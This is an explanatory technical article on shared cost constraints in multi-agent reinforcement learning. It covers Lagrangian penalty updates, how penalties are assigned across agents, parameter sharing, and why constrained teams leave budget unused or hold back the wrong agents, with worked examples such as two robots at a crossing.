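# Shared cost constraints in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why agents become too cautious

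## How several agents learn under one cost limit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Often the designer wants the team to maximize reward while keeping an undesirable quantity, called a cost, below a limit. Examples of costs include the electricity a district draws beyond its grid cap, the crash rate among a group of cars, and the number of orders a warehouse network turns away. A shared cost constraint is a single limit on a cost that depends on the behaviour of all the agents.

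A shared cost limit caps the total cost a team may cause but doesn't specify which agent should hold back. Teams often learn to give up far more reward than the limit requires, in large part because of how training turns the limit into a learning signal and what each agent can observe of it.

### From one learner to a team

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or more often into probabilities over actions. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Training runs many episodes and adjusts θ so that actions followed by high total reward become more likely. The total for one episode is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

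A limit on collisions, such as at most one per thousand steps, is usually easier to specify than a penalty to subtract from the reward for each collision. Parnika, Diddigi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Attention Actor-Critic algorithm for Multi-Agent Constrained Co-operative Reinforcement Learning* that nobody knows the right penalty weight in advance, and that finding it by trial and error gets harder with every constraint added.

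An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost at each step and a given limit on the expected total cost. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) is a book-length treatment of the framework for a single controller that has several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput, and optimises one of them subject to limits on the others.

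With N agents the model becomes a constrained Markov game. In the version that Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use, the environment is in state s_t at step t, and agent i sees only its own local observation o_i,t and picks an action a_i,t. All the choices together form the joint action a_t. The state and the joint action then determine the reward r, the cost c (never negative) and the odds of the next state. Averaging over episodes gives the expected total reward and the expected total cost:

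J_R = E[ Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t) ]

J_C = E[ Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t) ]

The team aims to maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d, where d is the budget. Because J_C is an average, a team meets a budget of 20 if half its episodes cost 10 and half cost 30. Limits on the worst episodes or on every step are usually stricter.

Local observations make the multi-agent problem much harder than the one-agent problem. Each agent acts only on what it has seen and randomises independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. This is called a product policy. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the standard model without a cost limit, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, and its worst-case complexity. A single agent that sees the full state can find an optimal policy in polynomial time. For a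 team with local observations and a finite horizon, finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, which in practice means that the computation required grows roughly doubly exponentially. Even without a cost limit, the methods in use therefore search for good policies and do not guarantee the best one.

### Whose cost, and whose reward

The term "multi-agent cost limit" covers several different things. One is a limit on a fully shared cost, such as a district's electricity use. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) train three buildings in CityLearn, a simulator of building energy use. At every step, the simulation adds up the district's net electricity use and compares it with a grid cap. Only the excess counts as cost, and it may total at most 28.76 kWh over an evaluation of 719 steps.

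This cost is the amount by which the buildings' combined use exceeds the cap, so how much one agent can lower it by using less depends on what the others use in the same hour. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the cap is 10 kWh an hour. In the first hour the buildings use 5, 4 and 3 kWh, a total of 12, so the cost is 2. In the second they use 4, 3 and 2, a total of 9, so the cost is zero. A building that saves 1 kWh in the first hour lowers the team's cost by 1, but the same saving in the second hour doesn't lower it at all. Even in the first hour, the saving doesn't lower the cost if another building has already cut its use by 2 kWh.

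Cao and colleagues compared two trained teams on the same episode. The buildings in one team used 89.2 kWh less electricity in total than those in the other, but their cost, measured as the excess over the cap, was only 1.64 kWh lower (23.78 kWh compared with 25.42 kWh). Nearly all the saving was in electricity use that was already under the cap.

Some shared costs cannot be measured separately for each agent. In one of the tasks that Zheng and colleagues study, three agents push a package around obstacles, and the cost is the package's overlap with an obstacle. In another, four agents must stay close enough together to keep a communication network connected, and no measurement of a single agent would show its part in a broken connection.

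A shared cost is simpler to handle when it is a sum of separate costs. Suppose a delivery fleet has one fuel allowance, each truck has a gauge that measures the fuel it uses, and J_C is the sum of the readings. Saving a litre lowers J_C by the same amount, whichever truck saves it and whenever. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) works with this kind of separable structure: each agent has its own state, no agent's actions affect the states of the others, and the global reward is the sum of individual rewards. The allowance still links the trucks, because fuel burned by one is unavailable to the others, but each truck's contribution to the total is known.

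With individual limits, each robot has its own collision count and its own ceiling, and it can't use another robot's unused allowance. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) formulates the problem this way, with a common reward and a separate set of cost functions and limits for every agent. An agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action, but other agents can still affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, a car that runs a red light may endanger nobody immediately but still cause a tangle in which other cars crash.

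Rewards can also be shared or individual. In the payload task, every agent receives the same reward, so their interests coincide. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) also uses this cooperative setting, with one shared reward, one team cost and one budget. By contrast, each building in CityLearn earns a reward for its own thermal comfort. Cao and colleagues judge such a team by its social welfare, a weighted sum of the agents' expected total rewards. In their experiments, all the weights are 1. Welfare replaces J_R in the team's problem, but no building receives it as its reward, so a policy that suits one building may be poor for the district.

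### A price on cost

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise one number, and the constrained problem has two. The usual bridge is the Lagrangian, which Altman (1998) analysed for constrained decision processes with a single controller:

L(θ, λ) = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The multiplier λ, which is never negative, sets the penalty per unit of cost. Training adjusts the policies to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If the team's cost exceeds the limit, J_C − d is positive and raising λ lowers L without bound, so policies that exceed the limit cannot be optimal. If the team's cost is below the limit, L is smallest at λ = 0, and the penalty disappears.

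While λ stays fixed, the term λd is a constant that no policy can affect. What remains is J_R − λJ_C, which is the expected total of r − λc. So at any given price the constrained problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with an adjusted reward, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The price then needs adjusting. A primal-dual method alternates between improving the policies at the current λ and updating λ by the rule

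λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

where η is a step size and training estimates J_C from recent episodes. With several constraints, each has its own multiplier and its own copy of the rule.

Take a budget of 20, a step size of 0.05 and a starting price of 0.5, and consider an action that brings the team 3 units of reward and 2.6 units of cost. At the starting price it nets 3 − 1.3 = 1.7 and is well worth taking. Three updates might go like this:

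| Update | Measured J_C | J_C − d | New λ | What the action nets at the new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | +10 | 0.5 + 0.50 = 1.0 | 3 − 2.60 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 24 | +4 | 1.0 + 0.20 = 1.2 | 3 − 3.12 = −0.12 |
| 3 | 18 | −2 | 1.2 − 0.10 = 1.1 | 3 − 2.86 = 0.14 |

After the second update, the penalty for the action exceeds its reward, so the policies learn to avoid it. After the third, the reward exceeds the penalty again. The max in the rule matters only when λ is near zero. If λ had been 0.05 before the third update, the sum would have been −0.05 and the rule would have set λ to 0. Without the max, λ would have become negative, which would reward the team for causing cost.

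The penalty weight λ settles when either the team's cost J_C equals the limit d, or λ is zero and the team stays below the limit without any penalty. In the second case, the limit wasn't reducing the team's reward. The update rule therefore has no bias towards caution, because when the team's cost is below the limit, λ falls until higher-cost behaviour becomes worthwhile. If teams are still too cautious, something else in the training must be responsible.

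The update to λ is justified when the policies are the best possible ones for the current λ, because J_C − d then gives the right direction to move λ. Real policies are never quite optimal, which may be one reason agents become too cautious. The standard remedy is to update λ much more slowly than the policies, so that λ is nearly constant while they adapt. Zheng and colleagues caution that a finite number of noisy updates doesn't keep the team within its cost limit at each iteration.

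### Critics, and training in one place

Most current methods use centralised training with decentralised execution, where agents train together but each acts on its own observations. During training, the learning algorithm may use anything available in the simulator, including the full state and every agent's actions, as long as each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. Amato considers this the most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and says that to his knowledge nobody has formally defined it.

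The central information usually goes into a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from the current state. The advantage of an action is the actual outcome minus the critic's prediction. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Since the critic is used only in training, it can take the whole state as input without making the policies depend on it. A constrained method adds a cost critic, which predicts future cost, and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage.

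Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of actions according to their advantages. Its clipping rule removes the incentive to move a policy far in one update. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes MAPPO, the multi-agent form of PPO, as having centralised critics and decentralised actors. MAPPO is popular partly because *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) found it competitive on four cooperative benchmarks with methods that reuse old data. Many researchers had assumed those methods were more efficient.

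The plain method for a shared constraint is what one gets by putting these parts together. At every step, agent i trains on

r_i − λc

where r_i is its own reward, or the common reward r if the team has one, and c is the whole team's cost. In the electricity example with an excess of 2 kWh and a price of 1.1, each of the three buildings loses 2.2 from its reward for that hour, including any building that used almost nothing. With a common reward the signals are identical all the way down. If a joint action has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 1.5, the combined figure at λ = 1.1 is 2 − 1.65 = 0.35, and every agent's action at that step becomes a little more likely. At λ = 1.5 the figure is −0.25 and every agent's action becomes a little less likely, whichever of them brought the cost about.

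This design was in use by 2019, when Diddigi, Reddy and colleagues presented what they describe as the first multi-agent actor-critic algorithms for constrained, fully cooperative games in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Such algorithms train a policy, the actor, alongside a critic. In their scheme, an inner actor and critic improve the policies at the current λ, while an outer critic estimates the constrained cost, which is used to update λ on a slower timescale. They tried it with one controller for all agents, with fully independent learners, and with central critics and separate actors, the arrangement that later became standard. In one test, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid to a target, with a penalty each time they entered the same square and limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on the expected penalty.

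Parnika and colleagues kept the scheme and gave the critics attention, a mechanism that weights the information from other agents by its relevance. They argued that reward and cost call for different information. A warehouse robot needs to know where the goods are to collect them, and how far away the other robots are to avoid hitting them. In the same year Gu and colleagues published MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, now the usual baselines, for the case of individual limits. Their formulation gives each agent separate costs, which Zheng and colleagues describe as the general assumption in constrained multi-agent work. But the penalties in the 2019 algorithms already depended on the joint action. The early shared-cost methods could not treat the agents differently when applying penalties.

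### Why charging everyone is not double counting

One objection to the plain method is that it counts the same excess more than once. If the district exceeds its cap by 2 kWh and three agents are each penalized for 2 kWh, the team seems to have been penalized for 6 kWh. This might suggest that the repeated penalty makes constrained teams too cautious, and that each agent should be penalized for only a third of the excess.

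For a team with a common reward, the conclusion is wrong. The team wants to maximise J_R − λJ_C. To improve that quantity by adjusting agent i's parameters, one needs its gradient with respect to θ_i, the direction in which a small change to θ_i raises the quantity fastest. The probability of a joint action is a product of individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(a | o) = log π₁(a₁ | o₁) + … + log π_N(a_N | o_N)

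Only one term in the sum contains θ_i, so differentiating with respect to θ_i leaves agent i's own term multiplied by the full team signal, r − λc, summed over the episode. Agent i computes the same quantity in the plain method. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, prove the general result: when all agents receive the same payoff and learn simultaneously, each following its own gradient, they make the same updates as a single algorithm that adjusts all the policies jointly. Their theorem has no constraint in it, but it still applies when λ is fixed, because r − λc is then a common payoff.

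The "fair" split leads agents to incur too much cost, as a small example shows. Two agents choose activity levels x₁ and x₂. The team's reward is 10x₁ − x₁² + 10x₂ − x₂², its cost is x₁ + x₂, and the penalty per unit of cost is 4. The team's reward minus its penalty is highest when 10 − 2x₁ − 4 = 0, so x₁ = 3, and likewise x₂ = 3. If agent 1 is penalized for the team's whole cost, it solves the same equation, because agent 2's part of the penalty, 4x₂, is a constant that agent 1 cannot change. If each agent is penalized for only half the team's cost, agent 1 solves 10 − 2x₁ − 2 = 0 and chooses 4, as does agent 2. The team's cost is then 8 instead of the optimal 6, because each agent ignores half the cost of its own activity.

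The apparent surplus arises because each agent also receives the whole team's reward. At the best point, the reward is 42 and the priced cost is 24, so each agent's signal is 18. The two signals add up to 36, twice the team's true net, but doubling an objective doesn't move its maximum. Giving each agent the full reward but only half the cost would distort the result.

Even that distortion is temporary if λ can adjust. With a budget of 6, a team whose agents are each penalized for half the cost exceeds the budget, so λ rises to 8 and the effective penalty returns to 4. Scaling every agent's penalty by the same factor changes how the team reaches its final behavior, but not the behavior itself. So neither the full penalty nor an equal split can by itself explain why a team remains too cautious.

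Penalizing every agent for the full cost gives each one a gradient that points in the right direction on average but can be very noisy. Zheng and colleagues argue that an agent that helped with the task at some step, and contributed nothing to the violation, should not be penalized there. If the agent's actions don't affect the cost, the penalties that follow them cancel out in expectation and add nothing to its gradient. But training uses a limited batch of episodes, in which the penalties cancel only roughly, so an agent can learn to avoid a good action because a teammate happened to crash at the time. This noise presumably grows with the number of teammates.

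When agents have separate rewards, penalising each one for the full team cost is correct for the sum of their rewards only if no agent's actions affect another's reward. Suppose that agent 1 receives only 10x₁ − x₁² as its reward and is still penalised for the whole cost. Its equation is the same as before, because its activity affects no reward but its own. If a robot parks in a corridor that its neighbour needs, however, its signal includes the full cost to the team but omits the neighbour's lost deliveries. Dividing the cost by N would not correct this, because the neighbour's reward would still be missing from the signal.

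## What makes caution excessive

A cost limit often lowers the reward a team can earn, so a constrained team that earns less than an unconstrained one may be behaving as it should. Its caution is excessive only if it could earn more without exceeding the limit.

The natural reference point is the best joint policy that meets the constraint. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) defines optimal policies for a team constraint in this way, as the ones with the highest return among the joint policies within the limits. Write J* for the reward of that best policy and J_free for the best reward with no limit at all. For a team that stays within its budget, the shortfall from J_free has two parts:

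J_free − J_R = (J_free − J*) + (J* − J_R)

The constraint itself lowers the best achievable return by J_free − J*. No training method can recover this loss, so the caution behind it is justified. The remaining loss, J* − J_R, is excessive conservatism. When agents have separate rewards, social welfare replaces J_R.

Caution can be excessive in two ways. A team has unspent budget if its cost stays below d even though incurring more cost would raise its reward. It has misallocated restraint if it uses the whole budget but the wrong agents hold back.

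Cao and colleagues read cost alongside reward to distinguish the two forms of excessive caution. They compared teams that shared the penalty equally with teams that learned how much of it each agent should bear. In CityLearn, learning the shares raised mean welfare from −16,870 to −14,510, while the cost hardly changed, from 28.44 to 28.73 kWh against a budget of 28.76. The equal-penalty team was already using nearly its whole budget but could still have gained comfort, which suggests that its restraint was misallocated. In Harvest, a simulation in which seven agents gather a common resource, welfare rose from 42.7 to 50.3 as the cost rose from 33.2 to 36.8. The budget there was 68, so both teams left almost half of it unused. Both gains are averages over three training runs and are smaller than the standard deviation of the equal-penalty team's welfare, so they illustrate the two forms but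 are weak evidence for them.

### Two robots at a crossing

For example, two robots reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each either goes or waits. One goes with probability p and the other with probability q, independently. Each robot that goes earns the team a reward of 1, so the expected reward is p + q. If both go, they collide at a cost of 1, so the expected cost is pq. The budget is d = 0.01, or one collision per hundred meetings on average.

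Without a limit, both robots would always go, earning a reward of 2 but always colliding. With the limit, the best policy uses the whole budget, because going more often always raises the reward. So q = 0.01/p, and the reward is p + 0.01/p. The reward is lowest in the middle of p's range and highest at the ends, where one robot always goes, the other goes one time in a hundred, and the reward is 1.01.

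In this example, a central controller could not do better than robots that choose independently. It could send both robots with probability x, at most 0.01, and exactly one robot the rest of the time. That earns 2x + (1 − x) = 1 + x, which is again at most 1.01.

| Policy | p | q | Reward | Cost | Excess (J* − J_R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | over budget |
| Best within the limit | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
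| Identical robots | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Each safe whatever the other does | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

If the robots follow identical policies, p² can be at most 0.01, so each goes one time in ten. They use the full cost budget but get only a fifth of the reward possible within it. Their reward is 1.8 below the unconstrained 2. The constraint makes 0.99 of that loss unavoidable, and the other 0.81 is excess, all of it from misallocated restraint. The robots are interchangeable, so either could wait while the other goes, but most of the time both wait.

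In the last row, each robot must keep the collision rate within the limit even if the other always goes. Neither can then go more than one time in a hundred, so the team's collision rate is only a hundredth of the limit.

The unused fraction of a budget is a poor guide to how much reward a team has given up. If the two robots use the whole budget but keep identical policies, their reward rises only from 0.02 to 0.2. If they instead keep the cost at 0.0001, but one robot always goes and the other goes once in ten thousand meetings, the reward is 1.0001. This recovers nearly all of the lost reward without any extra cost.

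### Why neither robot moves first

At p = q = 0.1, neither robot can improve the team's result by changing only how often it goes, because going more often would break the limit and going less often would reduce the team's reward.

The same holds along a whole curve of policies. For a given q, the limit allows p up to 0.01/q. Reward rises with p, so the best choice is exactly 0.01/q, as long as that is no more than 1. The other robot's calculation is the same with p and q swapped. Every pair with pq = 0.01 and both probabilities between 0.01 and 1 is therefore a generalised Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither robot can gain by changing only its own policy while still meeting the shared constraint. The pair (0.2, 0.05) earns 0.25, (0.5, 0.02) earns 0.52 and (1, 0.01) earns 1.01. The identical pair, (0.1, 0.1), earns 0.2, the lowest reward on the curve.

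Oddly, the team that earns only 0.02 is easier to improve. From p = q = 0.01, one robot can reach the best policy just by raising its own probability to 1. Only its individual safety rule prevents this.

The multiplier differs along the curve too. The Lagrangian for the crossing is

L = p + q − λ(pq − 0.01)

and its slopes are 1 − λq for the first robot and 1 − λp for the second. At the identical point both slopes are zero when λ = 10. At the best point the second robot's slope is zero when λ = 1, and the first robot, with a slope of 0.99, would go even more often if it could. Identical robots therefore settle at a collision price ten times higher than the best pair needs, for the same number of collisions. A high multiplier may look like a sign that the task and the limit are in severe conflict. Here it mostly reflects how badly the team uses its budget.

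To see what sort of point the identical policy is, hold λ at 10 and move the probabilities slightly, to 0.1 + u and 0.1 + v. The Lagrangian becomes

L = 0.2 − 10uv

If only one robot moves, uv is zero and L stays the same. If both move, L falls when they move the same way and rises when they move in opposite directions. The identical point is therefore a saddle, like a mountain pass that is a high point along one path and a low point along another.

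Robots that train separately can move away from the point where each goes with probability 0.1. Suppose chance puts their probabilities at 0.11 and 0.09. Each robot's slope is 1 minus ten times the other's probability, so the first robot's slope is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and the second's is 1 − 1.1 = −0.1. The first therefore learns to go more often and the second less often, and the difference grows with each update.

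### When the robots share one network

Now suppose both robots run the same network and receive the same input. Then p = q whatever the weights are, and at λ = 10 the Lagrangian is 2p − 10p² + 0.1, which peaks at p = 0.1. Because p and q can no longer move in opposite directions, the saddle has become a maximum, and more training will not move the robots away from it.

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for a simpler game with no cost limit. Two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. If they share a policy that picks the first action with probability α, their expected reward is 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. With separate policies, stochastic gradient training can escape the saddle point and reach 1.

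*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld et al., 2022) gives the general theory for teams with a common payoff. It proves that if no small change made by all interchangeable players together can improve a symmetric policy, no single player can improve it either. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose one player could gain by switching to some action, and every player shifts a tiny amount of probability towards it. When the shift changes anyone's action, it almost always changes only one player's, so the team would gain and the original policy could not have been the best nearby.

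If a shared network has settled on a poor policy, copying the network and retraining one robot's copy therefore won't fix it. At least two robots have to change. Emmons and colleagues also prove that, outside a class of degenerate games, small changes in different directions can improve a symmetric optimum whenever it involves randomising. Both theorems apply to the crossing with λ fixed at 10, because both robots then receive the same payoff: −8 if both go, 1 if one goes and 0 if neither does. When Emmons and colleagues tested randomly generated games, the best symmetric policy randomised in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the numbers of players and actions. It didn't randomise in any of the games that reward everyone for choosing the same action.

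Randomising at least lets identical robots use their budget. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) points out that a shared deterministic policy gives every agent the same output when their observations are symmetric. At the crossing, the only such policy within the limit would make both robots wait forever.

There are still good reasons to share a network. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* compared shared and separate networks on ten StarCraft battle maps. Agents with a shared network won more often on every map, with win rates of 88% versus 11% on one of them. Constrained methods share networks too. Zheng and colleagues, for example, use one set of parameters for all the agents' policies.

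It matters whether the network's input distinguishes the agents. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the usual remedy, an extra input that identifies each agent so that the agents can behave differently. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the agents' policies became fully symmetric in experiments without these identifiers.

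Ordinary observations are sometimes enough for agents to share a policy without any loss in performance. *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (2022) identifies a class of games where this is possible, such as a navigation task in which agents spread out to cover several landmarks. In other games, sharing can greatly reduce performance. *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs a game with two groups of agents in which the best shared policy gets exponentially worse as the groups grow. The robots at the crossing would probably need only an input showing which road each had come from.

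### Low cost before the task is learned

A team can also have a low cost because it hasn't learned to do anything yet. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a clear example. Their method, CA-MAMBA, learns a simulator of the environment (a world model) and trains the agents mostly on simulated episodes, so it needs far fewer interactions with the real task. They compared it with two baselines from Gu and colleagues, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian.

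In the three continuous-control tasks, several agents move one simulated robot, each controlling different joints. In Ant 2×4, for example, two agents control four joints each. The cost budget is 25 per episode. Cost builds up while the robot's body exceeds a set speed, so a robot that can barely walk incurs almost none.

| Task | Method | Reward, 1M interactions | Cost, 1M | Reward, 10M | Cost, 10M |
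|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant 2×4 | MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,836 | 17.4 | – | – |
| Ant 4×2 | MACPO | 374 | 0.3 | 1,287 | 23.6 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 562 | 0.3 | 1,866 | 0.1 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 1,574 | 0.5 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah 2×3 | MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| | MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |
| | CA-MAMBA | 2,527 | 16.6 | – | – |

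After a million interactions, the baselines look extremely cautious, with little reward and almost no cost. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute the low cost to an undeveloped gait. The later results support this for the Ant tasks. With ten times the training, MAPPO-Lagrangian more than tripled its reward on both, while its cost never rose above 1.4. On Ant 4×2 it ended with more reward than CA-MAMBA had at a million interactions, at a cost of 0.1. So even a trained team that uses almost none of its cost budget may have given up very little reward.

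On HalfCheetah, by contrast, nine million further interactions raised MAPPO-Lagrangian's reward only from 791 to 1,141, still at zero cost, while CA-MAMBA had reached more than twice that reward within the same budget. The gap could well come from MAPPO-Lagrangian leaving its cost budget unused, but CA-MAMBA's agents also exchange messages before they act. Without messages, their mean reward fell to 982 and their cost rose to 64, with huge differences between runs, so some of the gap may come from communication.

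The best evidence of unused budget in this work comes from a test of CA-MAMBA on HalfCheetah, in which Shmueli and Shperberg made the multiplier's step size ten times larger and changed nothing else. Cost fell from 16.6 to 0.0 and reward from 2,527 to 1,149, although the agents had already been within their budget. In two other sets of runs, with no penalty on cost, the same learner averaged rewards of 2,550 and 2,683, at costs of 400 and more. The limit itself thus seems to reduce reward very little on this task, which would mean that nearly all of the 55% drop came from excess caution. Each average comes from only three runs, and the runs without a penalty varied a great deal, so the exact share due to caution is uncertain.

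### Limits that do not bind, and teams meant to be careful

Some constraints don't bind, meaning they leave the best reachable reward unchanged. Agents can then stay far below the budget without giving up reward. Patel and Truong report an example in *Co2PO*, which tests a method whose agents warn each other of predicted hazards. In SafetyAntMultiGoal-0, all five methods they compared, including the two that ignored cost, had zero cost against a budget of 25. Final rewards still ranged from 0.14 to 10, and MAPPO-Lagrangian got a higher reward than plain MAPPO, 6.08 to 2.44. With zero cost, there was no penalty to make the agents cautious, so the differences must come from how well each method learned.

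The simplest check is to train a team without the limit and measure its cost. If that cost is within the budget d, the limit probably isn't constraining the team. The multiplier provides a second check, because it can converge to a positive value only if the cost equals the budget, a property called complementary slackness. If the multiplier is clearly positive while the cost stays well below d, training has not converged, and the team may be more cautious than it needs to be.

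This doubt applies to the Harvest result. Cao and colleagues compared only constrained teams, all far below the budget of 68, so their comparison doesn't establish that the limit was binding.

A designer may also want a careful team. Shmueli and Shperberg, for example, describe RMIX as a method that optimises the mean of each agent's worst returns instead of the ordinary average. A team with that aim will often pass up risky rewards, and whether it is too cautious depends on how it compares with the best policy for the same aim.

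Risk aversion doesn't justify all caution, though. Suppose the owner of the two robots wants no more than one collision in 10,000 meetings. The pair in which each robot goes one time in a hundred now uses its whole budget, so it can't be faulted for leaving some unused. But it still earns only 0.02, when 1.0001 is possible at the same risk.

### What an experiment has to report

An experiment needs three comparisons to show how much of a team's caution is excessive. The first compares the team's cost with its budget, which distinguishes a team that leaves budget unused from one that uses its budget but is cautious in the wrong places. The second compares the team's reward with that of an unconstrained team after the same amount of training, which helps to show whether the limit binds and whether the learner can do the task at all. The third compares the team's reward with that of a centrally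 controlled team under the same limit, in which one policy receives all observations and chooses all actions.

The central team matters most, because its reward is an estimate of J*. Diddigi and colleagues included such a controller in their 2019 experiments. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, so a central policy for a large team may train poorly and make the estimate of J* too low. The central policy also has information that the separate agents lack, so some of the gap may come from acting on local observations. Changing how the penalty works would not close that part of the gap.

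Patel and Truong claim that MAPPO-Lagrangian converges to overly conservative policies, and their results allow a partial check of this claim without a central team for comparison. On HalfCheetah 2×3, again with a budget of 25, unconstrained MAPPO had a return of 3,068 at a cost of 667. MAPPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1,882 at a cost of 1.1, and Co2PO had 2,018 at a cost of 15.2. MAPPO-Lagrangian's return was 1,186 below that of the unconstrained team, but much of this shortfall may be unavoidable because the unconstrained team's cost was about 27 times the budget. Co2PO's result shows that a return at least 136 higher was possible within the budget if the agents may send messages. The remaining 1,050 could reflect either justified or excessive caution.

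Even the improvement of 136 may reflect more than a difference in caution. MAPPO-Lagrangian started with a multiplier of 0.78 and Co2PO with 0.1, and Co2PO's policies used a learning rate more than five times higher. The baseline's behaviour also depends heavily on the set-up. In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments, MAPPO-Lagrangian earned 1,141 on the same task with the same budget, over 700 less than in Patel and Truong's. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shmueli and Shperberg averaged over training episodes while Patel and Truong ran separate evaluations with deterministic actions, but the gap is much larger than the improvement of 136.

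### The opposite failure

Agents can also show too little caution because each one receives only part of the penalty. For example, if the identical robots each received half of a fixed penalty of 10, they would collide at four times the permitted rate. An adjustable multiplier would eventually correct this, as with the split penalty in the earlier example, but the team would exceed its limit until then.

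One agent can sometimes be right to ignore the penalty. In the best policy for the crossing, one robot always goes and the other does nearly all the waiting. The risk is that every agent ignores the penalty, or that the agents that could reduce the cost with little loss of reward have almost no share of it. Cao and colleagues allow for a small minimum share, which keeps every agent exposed to the penalty.

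However, a cost above the budget doesn't prove that agents are ignoring the penalty. In a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight soldiers, Shmueli and Shperberg counted every lost soldier as a cost, and also counted the survivors if any enemies remained at the end. With no penalty for cost, the agents' average cost was 5.28 and they won 63% of their battles. With cost and reward weighted equally, their average cost was 1.75 and they won 97%. With five times that weight on cost, the agents learned to avoid combat, so they won no battles and incurred the maximum cost of 8.

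## Splitting the shared limit into separate permissions

A designer can split the shared budget d before training begins, giving each agent i its own cost limit d_i so that the limits add up to d. If the team's cost is the sum of the agents' own costs, the team stays within d whenever every agent stays within its own limit.

Splitting the limit makes the problem much easier because each agent then has its own constrained decision problem, with its own cost and multiplier, and standard single-agent algorithms apply. An agent's training signal no longer includes its teammates' costs, and the agent can act without knowing what they are doing.

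However, a split rules out many joint policies that the shared limit would allow. Any joint policy that meets all the separate limits also meets the shared one, so the best reward under the split is at most J*. Any difference is excessive conservatism that even perfect training can't remove. At the two-robot crossing, separate safety rules cut the best reward from 1.01 to 0.02.

When the total cost is the sum of the agents' costs and the limit applies to its expected value, at least one split lets the agents do as well as they could under the shared limit. This split sets each agent's limit to its expected cost under the best joint policy that satisfies the shared limit. However, finding those expected costs means solving the original problem.

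### Equal shares

Without that knowledge, the obvious choice is to give each agent d/N. Suppose ten agents share a cost limit of 10. Two of them must each incur a cost of 5 to do their work, and the other eight need to incur none. With equal shares, each agent may incur a cost of only 1, so the team uses 2 and leaves 8 unused. If each unit of cost brings one unit of reward, the team earns 2 when it could have earned 10.

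Equal shares can also hurt a team that uses its whole budget. Suppose two agents share a budget of 5, cause costs x₁ and x₂, and earn 12x₁ − x₁² and 6x₂ − x₂². With 2.5 each, they earn 32.5 in total. With x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 1, they earn 37, the most the budget allows. A little extra budget is worth 7 per unit to the first agent and 1 to the second at the equal split, but 4 to both at the best split. If each agent trained under its own limit, its multiplier would settle at the marginal value of its budget, so multipliers of 7 and 1 would show that the first agent's limit is too low relative to the second's.

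Differences between agents matter less if they even out over time. Suppose the shared limit is 10 and, in each episode, two of the ten agents are chosen at random to need 5 each. Each agent then needs 1 on average, so splitting an average limit equally loses nothing. If the limit instead applies to every episode, an agent with a limit of d_i (up to 5) can use it in only a fifth of the episodes, so the team uses 2 on average however the designer divides the 10.

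### Separate reserves

Limits on single episodes also require a safety margin, because costs vary randomly. Suppose 100 agents have independent, normally distributed costs with a standard deviation of 1, and the total must stay within its limit in 99% of episodes. Variances of independent costs add, so the total has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 2.33 standard deviations only 1% of the time. The team must therefore keep its average total cost about 23 below the limit.

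If each agent must instead meet its own limit in 99% of episodes, each needs a margin of 2.33, and the margins add up to 233. With a total limit of 300, a team sharing the limit can plan for an average cost of 277, but agents with separate limits can plan for a combined average of only 67.

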